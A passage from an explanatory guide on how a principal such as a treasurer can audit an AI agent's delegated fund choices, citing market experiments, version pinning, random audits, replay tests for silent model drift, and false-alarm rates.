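The sample was small and made up of volunteers from a single company, so the rankings are weak evidence that people can't tell the difference at all. The fairness ratings are more informative, because someone who sells a bike for $38 and thinks the price is reasonable has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic could see the difference only because it had run the same market several times.

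Haiku's disadvantage probably came more from weaker bargaining than from a different preference, but a mismatch is just as hard for a treasurer to notice. A well-argued report on (12, 35) may satisfy her if she never sees the alternatives. To compare, she can give the same menu to a second model or choose a fund herself before reading the first model's answer.

In Project Deal, stronger instructions did not make up for a weaker model. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. A treasurer who suspects her agent is performing badly should therefore test another model as well as rewriting the prompt.

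### What to record and when to retest

For every decision, the treasurer should save the full prompt, the settings, the model's choice, and the menu exactly as the model saw it, including the order of the funds. If the model searches for funds itself, she should also save the ones it found and rejected. Otherwise, she could see a sensible choice between two funds and never learn that the model had rejected a better one.

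She should also record the exact version of the model. Buchanan and Foster accessed most of their commercial models through fixed version names, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through a name ending in "latest". A provider can point such a name at a new model without the customer changing any software. Dube treats a model silently updated in this way as no longer covered by the earlier test.

She can use the log to audit the decisions the model made alone. She picks some at random, hides the model's answers and makes the choices herself. If she samples 60 decisions and agrees with the model on all of them, she can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 5% of such menus. Where they disagree, she should calculate her loss as well as count the cases, because one large mismatch can be worse for her than many small ones.

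Replaying old menus can reveal a change in the model before it affects much money. The most useful menus have thresholds close to the model's β or near the ends of the referral range. Suppose Gemma 4's β rose from 0.0045 to 0.0055. By the fitted formula, its rate of choosing (12, 35) over (6, 20) would fall from 94% to 78%. In 50 replays, she would expect about 39 choices of (12, 35) instead of 47, a larger drop than chance would normally produce. She should mix the replays with ordinary requests, as she did with her earlier test pairs.

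If the principal replays 20 menus a week and investigates every result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, she will get about one false alarm a week. A threshold of one in a thousand would reduce this to about one a year. She should compare each replay with the last full test, because small changes can add up to a large one even if no single week looks unusual.

Dube suggests a similar approach to retesting, in which the principal sets a margin and runs a new test once the accumulated change could exceed it. The number of tests then depends on how much the model has changed, not on how many updates the provider has released. This works only if she can measure the change, and 20 menus may miss a change that affects other funds.

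The treasurer should therefore run the full test whenever she knows that the model, the prompt, the reasoning level or the format of the fund data has changed, and use the replays to catch changes that nobody told her about. Until the test is complete, she can keep using the old version if the provider still offers it, or have the model refer every choice to her.
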